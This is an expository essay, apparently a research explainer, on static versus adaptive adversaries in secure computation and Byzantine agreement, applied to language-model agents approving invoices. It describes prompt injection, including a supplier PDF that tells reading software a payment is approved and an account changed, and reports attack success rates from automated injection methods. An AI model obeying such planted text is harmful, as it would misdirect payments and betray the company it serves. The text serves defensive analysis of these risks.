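# Adaptive and static corruption, and what a prompt-injection attacker can really do

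## Who chooses the victims, and when

In distributed computing, a protocol is a set of rules that several parties follow to do something together over a network. The parties may be servers that hold copies of one database, companies that want a joint statistic without showing one another their data, or programs acting for their owners. Two bodies of theory deal with protocols in which some parties cheat. One is secure multiparty computation, in which parties compute a joint result from private inputs. Its two main requirements, according to Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021), are that each party should learn only its own output and that this output should be correct. The other is Byzantine agreement, in which all honest parties must settle on one value even though some parties behave arbitrarily.

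Theorems in both fields guarantee that a protocol works as long as the attacker stays within certain limits, so the theorems must specify exactly what the attacker can do. Researchers model the attacker as a single adversary who takes control of some parties and coordinates them. Taking control of a party is called corruption, and uncorrupted parties are called honest. The corruption budget, t, is the largest number of the n parties that the adversary may corrupt in one run. Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, treats budgets below n/3, from n/3 up to n/2, and from n/2 up to n−1 as separate ranges, because a designer can achieve different guarantees in each.

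Corruption can be passive or active. Under passive corruption, the party keeps following the rules, but the adversary reads its entire state, including every message it has received. Under active corruption (also called malicious or Byzantine), the adversary also decides what the party does, so the party may lie or send contradictory messages to different neighbours. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, puts two kinds between them: crashes, where a party stops for good, and omissions, where the adversary drops some of its messages.

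Suppose a company uses ten software agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. Each agent is a language model (a program that responds to text with text) with instructions, a memory and tools such as an email account and the accounting system. The agents discuss an invoice, then elect one of themselves to approve the payment, and the bank pays whatever that agent approves. Suppose also that an attacker can corrupt up to three of the ten. Smith (2001) uses nearly the same case in *Multi-party Quantum Computation* to explain why timing matters. If the players elect a small group to decide for them, an adversary who can wait will corrupt that group after the election.

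### From random faults to the strongest adversary

The weakest test condition has no adversary, and three of the ten agents, chosen at random, go wrong. The threat model in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates faulty language-model agents, which follow the protocol but err through limited ability or uncertainty, from adversarial ones, which ignore the protocol. The other agents cannot tell the two apart, but a designer should, because random faults are much easier to survive than faults placed by an opponent. Smith gives an example from quantum computing, where error-correction methods for a single machine assume that errors occur independently. Some of these methods rely on at most one error being likely at certain moments, and they fail when an opponent chooses where the errors occur.

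A static adversary chooses its victims before the run starts and keeps them to the end. *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) specifies that it chooses without knowing the parties' initial values or the results of their coin flips. It does know the protocol, so it knows every role that the protocol assigns permanently. Once the run begins, it sees whatever its victims see, and if the corruption is active, it also controls what they do.

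An adaptive adversary (older texts say "dynamic") chooses its victims during the run, within its corruption budget, using what it has seen so far. Lindell's examples are an outside hacker who breaks into a machine in the middle of a computation and a party that starts honest and later turns. Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues, in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols*, consider this the more realistic model, since hackers, viruses and insiders act on partial information they have gathered. They add that definitions and proofs are considerably easier in the static setting. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) notes that much of the work on agreement has assumed a static adversary, and the easier proofs are probably a good part of the reason. One important limit on an adaptive adversary is that it cannot take back a message its victim sent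 while still honest.

A strongly adaptive adversary can read a message as it is sent, corrupt the sender because of what it says, erase the message before anyone receives it, and have the sender issue another. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) calls this power after-the-fact removal and gives the example of an attacker who controls the routers through which the parties' messages leave. Abraham also lists adversaries slower than the plain adaptive one, such as the delayed adaptive adversary, whose corruptions take effect only after a fixed number of rounds. A mobile adversary can release victims as well as take new ones, so it holds at most t parties at any moment but may corrupt all of them over time.

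How much the adversary sees is a separate setting from when it chooses its victims. Abraham explains that with private channels, the adversary learns who sent a message to whom and how long it was, but not its content. In the full-information model, it reads every message and every party's internal state, so often only future coin tosses are hidden from it.

The invoice example shows how much each step up helps the adversary. The percentages are the adversary's best chance of controlling the agent that signs, assuming ten agents, three corruptions that always succeed, a fair lottery, and an adversary that cannot see inside honest agents.

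| How the group picks its signer | Random faults | Static | Adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent holds the post permanently | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A lottery picks the signer and announces it before it signs | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| A private lottery picks the signer, whose signature is the first public sign | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

In the last row, the adaptive adversary learns the signer's name too late, because the approval is already on its way to the bank. The strongly adaptive adversary intercepts the approval. Under full information, the private lottery would hide nothing, and the adaptive adversary's 30% would become 100% there too.

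### What a static proof already covers

People most often misread the top row of that table. An attacker who studies the company's documentation, finds the agent that directs the others (usually called the orchestrator) and puts all its effort there is still a static adversary, though it looks much cleverer than one who takes victims as they come. Beaver's standard definition lets the adversary corrupt any set of t parties or fewer, and a static proof has to hold for each such set. With ten agents and t = 3, there are 176 possible sets, and 46 of them contain the orchestrator. If corrupting the orchestrator breaks the protocol, then the protocol has no valid static proof, even for t = 1.

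So a report that attackers target the most influential agent is not, by itself, evidence that static security is inadequate. It may well be evidence against a weaker form of assurance. If the designers tested only random faults, their tests did not cover the attack. If their proof assumed an honest orchestrator, the attack breaks that assumption whether it happens a week before the run or in the middle of it.

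An adaptive adversary is more powerful than a static one only when something useful for choosing victims is decided or revealed during the run. Abraham remarks that a static adversary is always enough against deterministic protocols, "because there are no surprises for the adversary". Choosing the signer by lottery creates a surprise. *Formalizing Delayed Adaptive Corruptions and the Security of Flooding Networks*, by Matt, Nielsen and Thomsen, describes a less obvious one in the flooding networks that many decentralised systems use to spread messages. Each sender passes its message to a few randomly selected peers, and an adaptive adversary can corrupt exactly those peers and stop the message. Private inputs can also create surprises. Canetti and colleagues build a three-party protocol without a lottery, in which the adversary can use a secret that leaks early to decide whether a second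 corruption is worth making.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes BlockAgents, an agent framework with a fixed leader, and Trusted MultiLLMN, in which the leader rotates. When the leader rotates, an adversary gains by waiting to choose its victim only if the order of leaders is unpredictable. If the order is public beforehand, a static adversary can choose the leader of round seven before round one. Agent systems may also be unpredictable in ways that nobody designed. Language models sample their output, so which of the ten agents drafts the argument that the other nine end up repeating could differ from run to run, and that agent then has influence that an organisation chart would not show.

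The gain from choosing victims adaptively depends on the number of parties, n. Beaver argues that it hardly exists when n is fixed. An adaptive adversary must finish with some set of victims. With three victims out of ten there are 120 possible sets, so at least one set accounts for 1/120 or more of the adversary's successes, and a static adversary who starts with that set keeps at least that share. Security definitions ignore constant factors, so on paper the two are equally strong. Beaver's argument is about passive adversaries, and Canetti and colleagues later proved that it fails for active ones with as few as three parties. Even where it holds, the company with the invoices would care whether it loses its money every time or once in 120 attempts. Agent systems are small, so most of the difference between the two adversaries lies in this constant factor.

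### Corrupting an agent with text

An attacker can corrupt a language-model agent without breaking into a computer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's working context as a record that grows step by step. It starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's task. The agent then adds its own actions and whatever its tools return, such as web pages, emails and documents. Outsiders write much of what the tools return. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so an agent may obey a sentence planted in a document. This is prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text arrives through a tool result rather than from the user. In the invoice example, a supplier's PDF might contain a line, addressed to any software that reads it, stating that the payment is already approved and that the account number has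 changed.

Calling this "corruption" stretches the word, because the attacker has less power than the adversary in the proofs. That adversary reads its victim's whole state and dictates every later message. The attacker in *PIPETTE* can alter some of the tool results, but not the system prompt, the user's task, the agent's past actions, the model's weights or the software around it. Control is therefore often partial. He and colleagues score the attacker's task and the user's task separately, and one run can satisfy both. For example, the agent might pay the right invoice and also forward the list of suppliers to a stranger.

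A prompt injection can also fail. He et al. measure the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injected task. Two automated methods for writing injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, reached 33% and 69% while training against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After the researchers trained the model to resist the attacks each method found, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded in 27.5% and 47.5% of cases respectively, so training against PISmith, the more successful method, left the model more vulnerable than training against RL-Hammer. The researchers' own training procedure reduced the rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks, to between 0% and 10% across three models, even when attackers could try repeatedly. These figures come from the defence's developers, and other attackers may do better.

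An attacker's control may also be temporary. In the *PIPETTE* model, the planted text stays in the context until the task ends, and the next task begins with a clean record. An agent with long-term memory may carry the effects of planted text into later tasks, like a processor released by the mobile adversary in *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017). That adversary can rewrite any data its current victims store, and a processor it releases goes back to following the correct protocol, possibly on false data.

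Much of this mismatch does not affect the proofs. An actively corrupted party may do anything, including behave well most of the time, so a proof against full control also covers partial control. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore seems too sweeping in concluding that classical guarantees do not apply to networks of such agents. Its reasons include that agents turn bad gradually and that the number of bad agents changes while the system runs. But an adaptive adversary also adds victims during the run, and the theorem requires only that the total never exceeds t. Two of the survey's other points are stronger. Honest agents are themselves erratic, so agents that nobody attacked may account for some of the t corruptions the theorem allows. Infections can also spread from agent to agent, with nothing to stop them at t.

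The corruption budget is the part of the model that fits prompt injection least well. A hacker has to do extra work to break into a fourth server, but an attacker can send the same invoice to a fourth agent with no extra effort. If all ten agents read the document and each is compromised independently with probability 10%, more than three are compromised in about 1.3% of runs. At 47.5%, this happens in about 78% of runs. Independence is an optimistic assumption for ten copies of one model. If either all of them are compromised or none are, the 1.3% becomes 10%.

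Experimenters often skip the uncertain step of corrupting an agent. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, represents a compromised agent by writing malicious instructions into its system prompt, which the attacker in *PIPETTE* cannot reach. The *TAMAS* results therefore measure the effect of one bad agent on the others once it has been corrupted. To estimate the risk from an outsider, a reader has to multiply that effect by the probability that the outsider can corrupt an agent.

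### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on prompt injection often use the word "adaptive", but rarely for an adversary who picks victims during a run. He et al. observe that machine-learning papers apply it to attackers who know the defence, while security researchers apply it to attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. They call the first kind defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive. Both terms concern the wording of the attack, and their experiments have only one agent, so there is no victim to choose. "Static" is also used differently. In *PIPETTE*, a static attack is a pre-written injection that the attacker places once, without querying the agent. The term does not refer to a set of victims fixed in advance.

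An attacker can adapt the choice of victim, the wording of the injection, both, or neither. One who picks the permanent signer a month ahead and refines a single sentence over hundreds of trials is iterative-adaptive in the sense of *PIPETTE* but static in the sense used in the proofs. One who waits for the election and then sends the winner a stock phrase copied from the internet is an adaptive adversary using a static attack. When a paper reports that "adaptive attacks" defeat a defence, a protocol designer generally learns that a given agent is more likely to be corrupted than hoped, but not whether proofs against static corruption are enough.

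The two kinds of adaptivity may even interfere with each other. The strongest iterative searches that He and colleagues tested can need hundreds of trial runs per task, and an attacker who learns the signer's name at the election has only the time until the signature to run them. The attacker can avoid this problem by refining the message beforehand on a copy of the same model, if the company uses one that anybody can rent. The attacker must then still find out who won and get a single message to that agent before it signs.

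## Proofs about secure computation: when choosing victims late adds power

Waiting for an election before choosing a victim helps an attacker only if static proofs leave some attacks uncovered. In secure multiparty computation, cryptographers have worked out fairly exactly which attacks those proofs miss, and some of the gaps appear with only three parties. The gaps depend on how "secure" is defined.

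### The trusted party and the simulator

Suppose three companies want to know the average salary across all of them, but none wants to show its payroll to the others. If they all trusted the same accountant, each could send its figures privately, and the accountant would return the average and forget the rest. Secure function evaluation is the task of achieving the same result without a trusted accountant. The parties hold inputs x1 to xn, exchange messages according to a protocol, and learn f(x1, …, xn).

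Even the trusted accountant could not stop a corrupted company from lying about its own payroll, or two corrupted companies from subtracting their figures from the total to work out the third's. The definition therefore forbids only what the accountant would have prevented. In the version Canetti and colleagues use, for every adversary A who attacks the real protocol there must exist another adversary, the simulator S, who attacks the process with the trusted accountant and brings about essentially the same result. The result covers everything A saw, the names of the corrupted parties, and the outputs of the honest ones.

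The simulator S usually stages a mock run for A, playing the honest parties without knowing their inputs. Whenever A corrupts a party in the mock run, S corrupts the same party in the accountant's world and learns that party's input. If A cannot tell the mock run from a real one, the real protocol gave A nothing beyond what the accountant's answer would have given.

*Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) defines the order of events in the accountant's world when the adversary is adaptive. The simulator may first corrupt parties one at a time and replace their inputs. The accountant then collects all the inputs and computes the output. After that, the simulator may corrupt more parties, up to t in total, but it can no longer change any input. Much of the difference between static and adaptive security comes from this cutoff for changing inputs.

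Definitions also vary in how closely the two worlds must match. A perfect match means identical probability distributions, a statistical match allows a negligible difference, and a computational match allows any difference that no efficient test can detect. Definitions also differ in how much computing time the simulator gets. The 1996 paper shows why this matters with an example in which two parties hold x and y and want g(x ⊕ y), where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or and g is easy to compute but hard to invert. A protocol in which they announce x and y reveals both inputs. But a simulator with unlimited time could invert g and recover x from y and the output, so the protocol would count as secure. The paper therefore requires the simulator's running time to be comparable to the adversary's.

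### A bit that arrives too early

The example that Canetti and colleagues use to separate static from adaptive security has three parties. D holds two bits, s1 and s2. R1 should learn s1, R2 should learn s2, and D should learn nothing. The protocol is the obvious one:

1. D sends s1 to R1.
2. D sends s2 to R2.
3. Each receiver outputs the bit it received.

The adversary is active and may corrupt D, R1, both or neither, but never R2.

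The proof against a static adversary is short. If the adversary holds D, the simulator asks it which two bits it would send and gives them to the accountant as D's input. If the adversary holds R1, the simulator gets R1's proper output, s1, from the accountant and passes it on as though D had sent it. If the adversary holds both, the simulator gives the accountant an arbitrary first bit and the second bit that the adversary has prepared for R2. In every case, the simulation matches the real protocol perfectly.

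The adaptive attacker wants R2 to output 0 whenever the two bits are equal. It corrupts R1 first and reads s1. If s1 is 0, it stops. If s1 is 1, it corrupts D before step 2 and sends R2 a 0.

| s1 | s2 | Whom the attacker corrupts | What R2 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | R1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | R1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | R1 and D | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | R1 and D | 0 |

A simulator cannot copy this behaviour. When both bits are 1, R2 has to output 0, so the simulator must corrupt D and change its input before the accountant collects the inputs. The simulator has no information about the bits at that point, because R1 has no input to reveal. It therefore corrupts D equally often whatever the bits are, including when both are 0, where the real attacker leaves D alone. This remains true even if the simulator has more computing power or the proof requires only a computational match.

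An attacker who held D from the start could also have made R2 output 0, and the definition allows that because a corrupted party may lie about its input. The late attacker's advantage is that it can corrupt D only when that is useful. Suppose a fair coin sets both bits to 0 or both to 1. The attacker wins if the bits are 1, it has corrupted D and R2 outputs 0, or if the bits are 0 and D is still honest. The adaptive attacker always wins. Any static attacker wins half the time, and so does any simulator. This advantage matters when each break-in risks discovery. In the invoice example, an attacker could read an agent's first message about an invoice and corrupt that agent only if the sum is large.

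Canetti and colleagues trace the problem to the order of the protocol's steps. R1 learns s1 before D is committed to s2, so the adversary can use s1 to decide whether to change s2. Agents that report to one recipient and then to another give an adversary the same opportunity.

### A correction to weak secret sharing

Published work has contained an error of this kind. In 1989 Rabin and Ben-Or presented protocols that tolerate any corrupted minority, and claimed that one building block, weak secret sharing, was adaptively secure. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 1998) showed that the claim was false. In weak secret sharing, a dealer locks in a value. When the parties later open it, they should get that value or nothing, even if the dealer is corrupt.

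In a simplified version, the dealer chooses a polynomial f of degree at most t whose value at zero is the secret, and gives party i a signed share f(i). To open the secret, all parties show their signed shares. If the shares lie on one polynomial of degree at most t, the parties take its value at zero, and otherwise they get nothing. With n = 2t + 1 parties, a static adversary leaves at least t + 1 honest ones, and t + 1 shares fit at most one such polynomial. The honest parties' shares therefore fix the value when the sharing ends. The corrupted parties can make the opening fail, but they cannot change the value.

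An adaptive adversary can. Suppose there are seven parties and three corruptions, with party 1 as the corrupted dealer. The dealer uses two polynomials, the constant 10 and 10 + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3), which equals 4 at zero. The two agree at x = 1, 2 and 3. Parties 4 and 5 get shares from the second polynomial, and parties 6 and 7 from the first.

| Party | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Opened value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
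| Shares the dealer hands out | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 34 | 10 | 10 | |
| Shares shown if the attacker takes 4 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shares shown if the attacker takes 6 and 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 34 | 70 | 130 | 4 |

The corrupted dealer signs whatever replacement shares the attacker needs. In a sealed-bid auction, the attacker could wait for the other bids and then decide whether its own had been 10 or 4. *Efficient Multiparty Computations Secure Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 1999) describes this attack, though the numbers here are illustrative.

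The attack needs a corruption budget above n/3, and it works only when parties use weak secret sharing on its own. Rabin and Ben-Or's full protocol for verifiable secret sharing, which contains the weak version, is adaptively secure because its distribution phase puts all honest parties on the same polynomial. According to Cramer and colleagues, many researchers wrongly believed that a protocol with private channels and security against unlimited computing power was automatically safe from adaptive corruption.

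### A group that nobody could have guessed

Both attacks so far require the adversary to make a corrupted party misbehave. The 1996 paper by Canetti and colleagues opens with an example in which the adversary only has to read what corrupted parties hold. A dealer picks a small group of parties at random and splits a secret among them so that all the pieces together reveal it but any fewer reveal nothing. The dealer then publishes the list of members.

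Suppose the group has 10 of the 100 parties, and the adversary can corrupt any ten parties except the dealer. An adaptive adversary reads the list, corrupts the ten members and learns the secret. A static adversary must name its ten parties in advance, and it picks the right ones only about once in 17 trillion tries. In the original example, the group has √t members, where t is the number of parties the adversary can corrupt, so the adversary has far more corruptions than it needs. With 1,000 parties and t = 100, the group again has ten members. A static adversary then corrupts a tenth of the network but still corrupts the whole group only about once in 15 billion tries.

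Anyone who can see which parties the dealer sent messages to knows the list, even if the designer sensibly keeps it private. In a system of agents, someone could get it from the message log.

An adaptive adversary can use the protocol's messages to choose its victims even when the protocol has no special group. Canetti and colleagues describe a protocol in which every party publishes a commitment to a private bit. A commitment hides the bit and prevents the party from later revealing a different one. The protocol also supplies a hash function, which turns a long text into a short fingerprint. The adversary applies it to all the commitments, reads the fingerprint as a list of half the parties, and corrupts those. A simulator would have to publish commitments before it knows the bits and then open exactly the ones that the fingerprint picks out. Any simulator that managed this could be used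 to break the commitments or to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The harm to the honest parties is harder to identify in this case. The adversary learns the bits of the parties it corrupts, as any adversary would, and the protocol fails the definition because no one can produce a convincing mock run. The published list does much more direct harm, since it lets the adversary learn the dealer's secret.

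### When the adversary reads encrypted traffic

Many protocols assume private channels between the parties. On an open network, the natural replacement is to encrypt every message, which works against a static adversary. The simulator does not know what honest parties would say to one another, so it has them exchange dummy messages, such as encryptions of 0. The adversary will never corrupt the sender or the receiver, so it never sees the plaintexts.

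An adaptive adversary may corrupt the sender after the ciphertext (encrypted message) is sent. It then expects to find the original message and the random bits used to encrypt it in the sender's memory. The simulator has only just learned the sender's real input, and it may need to show that a dummy ciphertext encrypting a 0 contains a 1. It cannot do this with ordinary encryption, which in effect commits the sender to one message, because no ciphertext is a valid encryption of both 0 and 1. Anyone can check a claimed message and its random bits by encrypting again and comparing the result.

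This obstacle blocks the proof but does not provide an attack. In 1996, Canetti and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether the earlier protocols were adaptively secure when parties keep their records.

Feldman, and independently Beaver and Haber, had proposed erasure, in which every party ends each round by deleting the random bits and keys it used to encrypt and decrypt. An adversary who corrupts the party later finds nothing to check the dummies against, so the proof works. Erasure requires trusting each party to delete the data, which no other party can verify. The 1996 paper lists reasons for doubt: brokers keep records of their clients' orders, operating systems free old memory without wiping it or take periodic snapshots, and someone could attach a device that copies everything the protocol writes. Language-model agents fit the assumption especially badly, because an agent needs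 its earlier messages to continue its task.

The paper's solution, non-committing encryption, lets parties keep everything. To encrypt a bit, the sender feeds random bits r into a procedure, A0 for a zero and A1 for a one. In ordinary encryption the two procedures never produce the same ciphertext, but in a non-committing scheme they share a small set of possible ciphertexts. Genuine encryptions land in this set only with negligible probability, so decryption errors almost never happen. The simulator can generate a ciphertext c from this set together with two random-looking strings r0 and r1 such that A0(r0) = A1(r1) = c. When the adversary corrupts the sender, the simulator gives the adversary r0 or r1, depending on what the message should have been. No efficient test can distinguish these ambiguous ciphertexts from genuine ones.

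Given suitable cryptographic assumptions, Canetti and colleagues obtain protocols for any computable function that withstand adaptive corruption of fewer than a third of the parties, and standard techniques extend this to any number below half. These protocols require extra work because each transmitted bit needs its own run of the encryption protocol, including key setup. Their security also relies on honest parties departing from the protocol only by keeping records. If honest parties may choose their supposedly random numbers in some special way that outsiders cannot detect, the usual proof method cannot establish adaptive security for any non-trivial protocol, even over perfectly private channels.

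Such proofs are easy to get wrong. *On Adaptively Secure Multiparty Computation with a Short CRS* identifies a subtle problem in how proofs use one-message forms of non-committing encryption. The problem affected the published proof of a protocol for oblivious transfer, in which a receiver picks one of a sender's messages without revealing which. The paper supplies a complete proof that the protocol is secure.

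In *On the (Quantum) Communication Complexity of Secure MPC from a Random Oracle*, Hoover, Persiano and Yeo (2026) prove lower bounds on how much the parties must communicate. These bounds are for static adversaries, because a bound that holds even when the attacker is weak is the stronger result. They prove their own protocols secure against adaptive adversaries.

### When waiting gains nothing

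Adaptive security demands more than static security in some settings and the same in others. Canetti and colleagues worked out in which settings each holds for two definitions of security, one by Canetti and one by Dodis, Micali and Rogaway.

| Adversary | Definition and setting | Number of parties | Does adaptive security demand more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Canetti | Three or more | Yes |
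| Passive | Canetti, perfect match, unlimited simulator | Any | No |
| Passive | Canetti, any other setting | Few | No |
| Passive | Canetti, any other setting | Many | Yes, in some settings under standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Passive or active | Dodis, Micali and Rogaway | Any | No |

"Few" means that n grows no faster than the logarithm of the security parameter k. This parameter is a number, such as the key length, that the designer can raise to make attacks harder. The number of possible victim sets then stays polynomial in k, so a simulator has time to work through them.

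The proof for passive adversaries uses a game with n face-down cards. Each card stands for everything one party has seen, and the adversary turns cards over one by one, choosing each based on what the earlier ones showed. A static proof lets the simulator sample convincing contents for any fixed set of cards, but these samples are hard to combine. Suppose the adversary turns over card 1 first, then card 2 if card 1 is red or card 3 if it is black. A careless simulator samples card 1, gets red and so turns over card 2. It then takes a fresh sample for cards 1 and 2 together, in which card 1 may be black. The real adversary could never see that pair of cards. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the simulator resample until the cards are consistent with the choices that led to them.

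Repeated sampling is not slow on average. If a certain set of victims comes up only once in 1,000 runs, the simulator needs about 1,000 samples to match it, but only in that one run. Each possible set thus adds about one sample to the average, so the expected running time grows in proportion to the number of sets. When the static match is only approximate, the real adversary may rarely pick a set that the sampled views never lead to, and the loop would then never end. The equivalence still holds for slightly fewer parties, or for n up to the logarithm of k if the simulator may run too long with negligible probability.

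Against an active adversary the simulator cannot resample in this way, because it must give the accountant the corrupted parties' inputs, and the accountant answers only once. The definition of Dodis, Micali and Rogaway avoids this problem by requiring a committal round, a fixed point in the protocol by which the messages each party has sent and received determine its input. The adversary may learn outputs only after that point. The definition also requires a perfect match, puts no limit on the simulator's running time, and does not let the simulator rewind A. Under these conditions late corruption gives even an active adversary no extra power, for any number of parties.

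The three-party protocol has no such round, since R1 receives its output in step 1 and D's second bit is not fixed until step 2. If D had to commit to both bits before sending either, an attacker who saw s1 could no longer change s2. Canetti and colleagues note that many existing protocols have this structure. An agent system could adopt it too, for example by having every agent submit a sealed vote before any agent sees another's. Sealed votes would not satisfy the theorem's other conditions, but they would remove the opening that the three-party attack uses.

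### Perfect security and the time the simulator needs

For two decades, cryptographers commonly took these equivalences to mean that perfectly secure protocols need no separate proof of adaptive security. Asharov, Cohen and Shochat (2022) showed in *Static vs. Adaptive Security in Perfect MPC* that this is true only if the simulator's running time is unlimited.

Their counterexample is a protocol that computes a sum. Each party hides its input in a random polynomial and sends every other party one point on it, and the parties then add the points and read off the total. Before using its random numbers, each party passes them through a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A static simulator only has to compute the permutation, so it runs quickly. An adaptive simulator first invents the points that an honest party would have sent. If the adversary later corrupts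 that party, the simulator has to produce the original random numbers behind those points, which means inverting the permutation. They prove that a fast adaptive simulator could be used to do this with a probability too large to ignore. The protocol is therefore adaptively secure when everyone has unlimited computing power, but not when everyone must be efficient.

The simulator's speed matters when someone combines a perfectly secure protocol with ordinary cryptography, even though the protocol alone resists adversaries with unlimited computing power. Suppose the parties replace the private channels with non-committing encryption. The security argument then treats the simulator as part of an attacker on the encryption. Because the encryption is secure only against efficient attackers, the argument fails if the simulator is inefficient.

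The same paper proves a positive result about the best-known protocol of this type, published by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson in 1988. The protocol's passive version is adaptively secure with an efficient simulator as long as the adversary corrupts fewer than half of the parties. An earlier proof by Damgård and Nielsen covered only computations in which every output comes directly from a multiplication, and later work had relied on it without noticing the restriction. Asharov and colleagues expect their result to extend to active adversaries but do not prove it.

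Their survey of earlier separations includes protocols in which parties send very few messages and protocols in which only a few links connect one part of the network to the rest. Agent systems also tend to limit the number of messages they send. In the 1988 protocol, by contrast, every party communicates with every other.

### What guessing the victims costs

The equivalence theorems describe how security behaves as k grows, but a designer with seven agents needs an actual number. Counting the possible victim sets, as Beaver does, gives one for a single bad event. We can extend the count to active adversaries with an attacker that Canetti and colleagues construct for their proof about committal rounds.

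Suppose an observer could check after the run whether a particular bad event happened, such as a payment to the wrong account, and no static attacker that corrupts at most t parties can cause that event with probability above e. Let A be any adaptive attacker. For each allowed set B, we can build a static attacker A_B that corrupts all of B at the start but keeps those parties following the protocol while it runs A in the background. When A tries to corrupt a member of B, A_B gives A that party's memory and control of it from then on. If A tries to corrupt anyone outside B, A_B stops.

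In every run where A ends up with exactly the victims in B, A_B behaves exactly as A does. So the bad event and the victim set B occur together under A with probability at most e. Each run of A ends with one set of victims, and adding up the sets gives

Pr[bad event under A] ≤ N × e, where N = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,t)

and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i parties from n. For seven agents and t = 2, N is 1 + 7 + 21 = 29.

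| Parties | Corruptions | Allowed sets | Ceiling if e = 2^-40 | Ceiling if e = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 220 billion | 20% |
| 7 | 2 | 29 | 1 in 38 billion | none (116%) |
| 10 | 3 | 176 | 1 in 6 billion | none |
| 100 | 10 | 19.4 trillion | none | none |

The ceiling can be exact, as it is in the hidden group example. There are 17.3 trillion possible groups of ten, so a static attacker's best chance is 1 in 17.3 trillion, while the adaptive attacker succeeds every time. For cryptographic failures, a designer can usually make up for the loss with longer keys. With 100 parties, reducing e to 2^-80 lowers the ceiling to about 1 in 60 billion.

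The bound is consistent with the three-party protocol, which has only four allowed victim sets and a perfect static proof. The perfect proof makes the match with the accountant's world exact, but it doesn't make every bad event rare. In the coin game, each static attacker wins half the time, so e is 1/2 and the ceiling is 4 × 1/2 = 2, which rules out nothing. An adaptive attacker can therefore always win without violating the bound. The protocol is still insecure under the definition, because no simulator can win more than half the time. The same happens with weak secret sharing. Suppose a coin toss after the sharing decides whether the attacker has to open 10 or 4. An adaptive attacker always succeeds, while a static attacker succeeds at most half the time, apart from a negligible chance of forging a signature.

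Failure rates in experiments with language-model agents are measured in percent, and longer keys do not lower them. At e = 4% with seven agents, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, though this does not show that an adaptive attacker would succeed more often than a static one. Counting only the 21 pairs lowers the bound to 84%, but this shortcut fails for events that depend on who is still honest, such as two honest agents reaching different decisions. For the bound to keep an adaptive attacker's success rate below 5%, e would have to be below about 0.17%. Showing that by testing would take roughly 1,700 runs without a failure for each of the 29 sets, or about 50,000 runs in total.

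Those runs would also have to use the static attacker from the derivation, which controls its victims from the start but lets them behave perfectly until something in the conversation makes an attack worthwhile. If the compromised agents instead misbehave from their first message, the runs test a weaker attacker, and the measured rate may be well below e.

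## Proofs about Byzantine agreement: leaders, committees and the cost of adaptivity

Byzantine agreement has no secrets to protect, unlike secure computation, where several attacks worked because a secret leaked early. Each party starts with a value, say "pay" or "don't pay", and three requirements must hold for every combination of starting values. Parties that stay honest to the end must never decide on different values (agreement). If they all started with the same value, they must decide on that value (validity). They must all finish (termination). With no secrets to learn, an adversary can gain from being adaptive only when the protocol makes random choices that the adversary couldn't predict.

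### Protocols without random choices

*Sublinear-Round Byzantine Agreement under Corrupt Majority*, by Chan, Pass and Shi, describes the classic deterministic protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. One party, the sender, has a bit to announce, and the others must agree on it even if the sender cheats.

1. The sender signs its bit and sends it to everyone.
2. In round r, a party accepts a new bit if it arrives with signatures from at least r different parties, including the sender. The party adds its own signature and sends everything on to everyone.
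3. After round t + 1, a party that has accepted exactly one bit outputs it. Any other party outputs 0.

A corrupt sender can sign both bits and send them to different parties. But an honest party that accepts a bit before the last round passes it on, so every other honest party accepts it one round later. A bit that arrives in the last round carries t + 1 signatures, at least one from an honest party that has already sent the bit to everyone.

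If an adaptive attacker can break a deterministic protocol for some combination of starting values, a static attacker can too. Once the values and the adaptive attacker's strategy are fixed, the run can unfold in only one way, so the attacker always corrupts the same parties. A static attacker can therefore corrupt those parties from the start, let each one follow the rules until the moment the adaptive attacker would have taken it, and then act identically. The ability to erase messages gives the adaptive attacker no advantage either, because a party corrupted from the start can withhold its message. In *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, Efron (2026) therefore calls the distinction between static and adaptive adversaries irrelevant for deterministic protocols.

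Any deterministic protocol that tolerates t corruptions needs at least t + 1 rounds, and the number of messages must grow with the square of t. For ten agents that tolerate three corruptions, four rounds is practical. Their protocol can stay deterministic even though language models are random, if each model supplies only a starting value and ordinary software does the signing, counting and forwarding. With 1,000 parties and 300 corruptions, the minimum is 301 rounds, so designers of large systems use randomized protocols.

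### Committees drawn by lot

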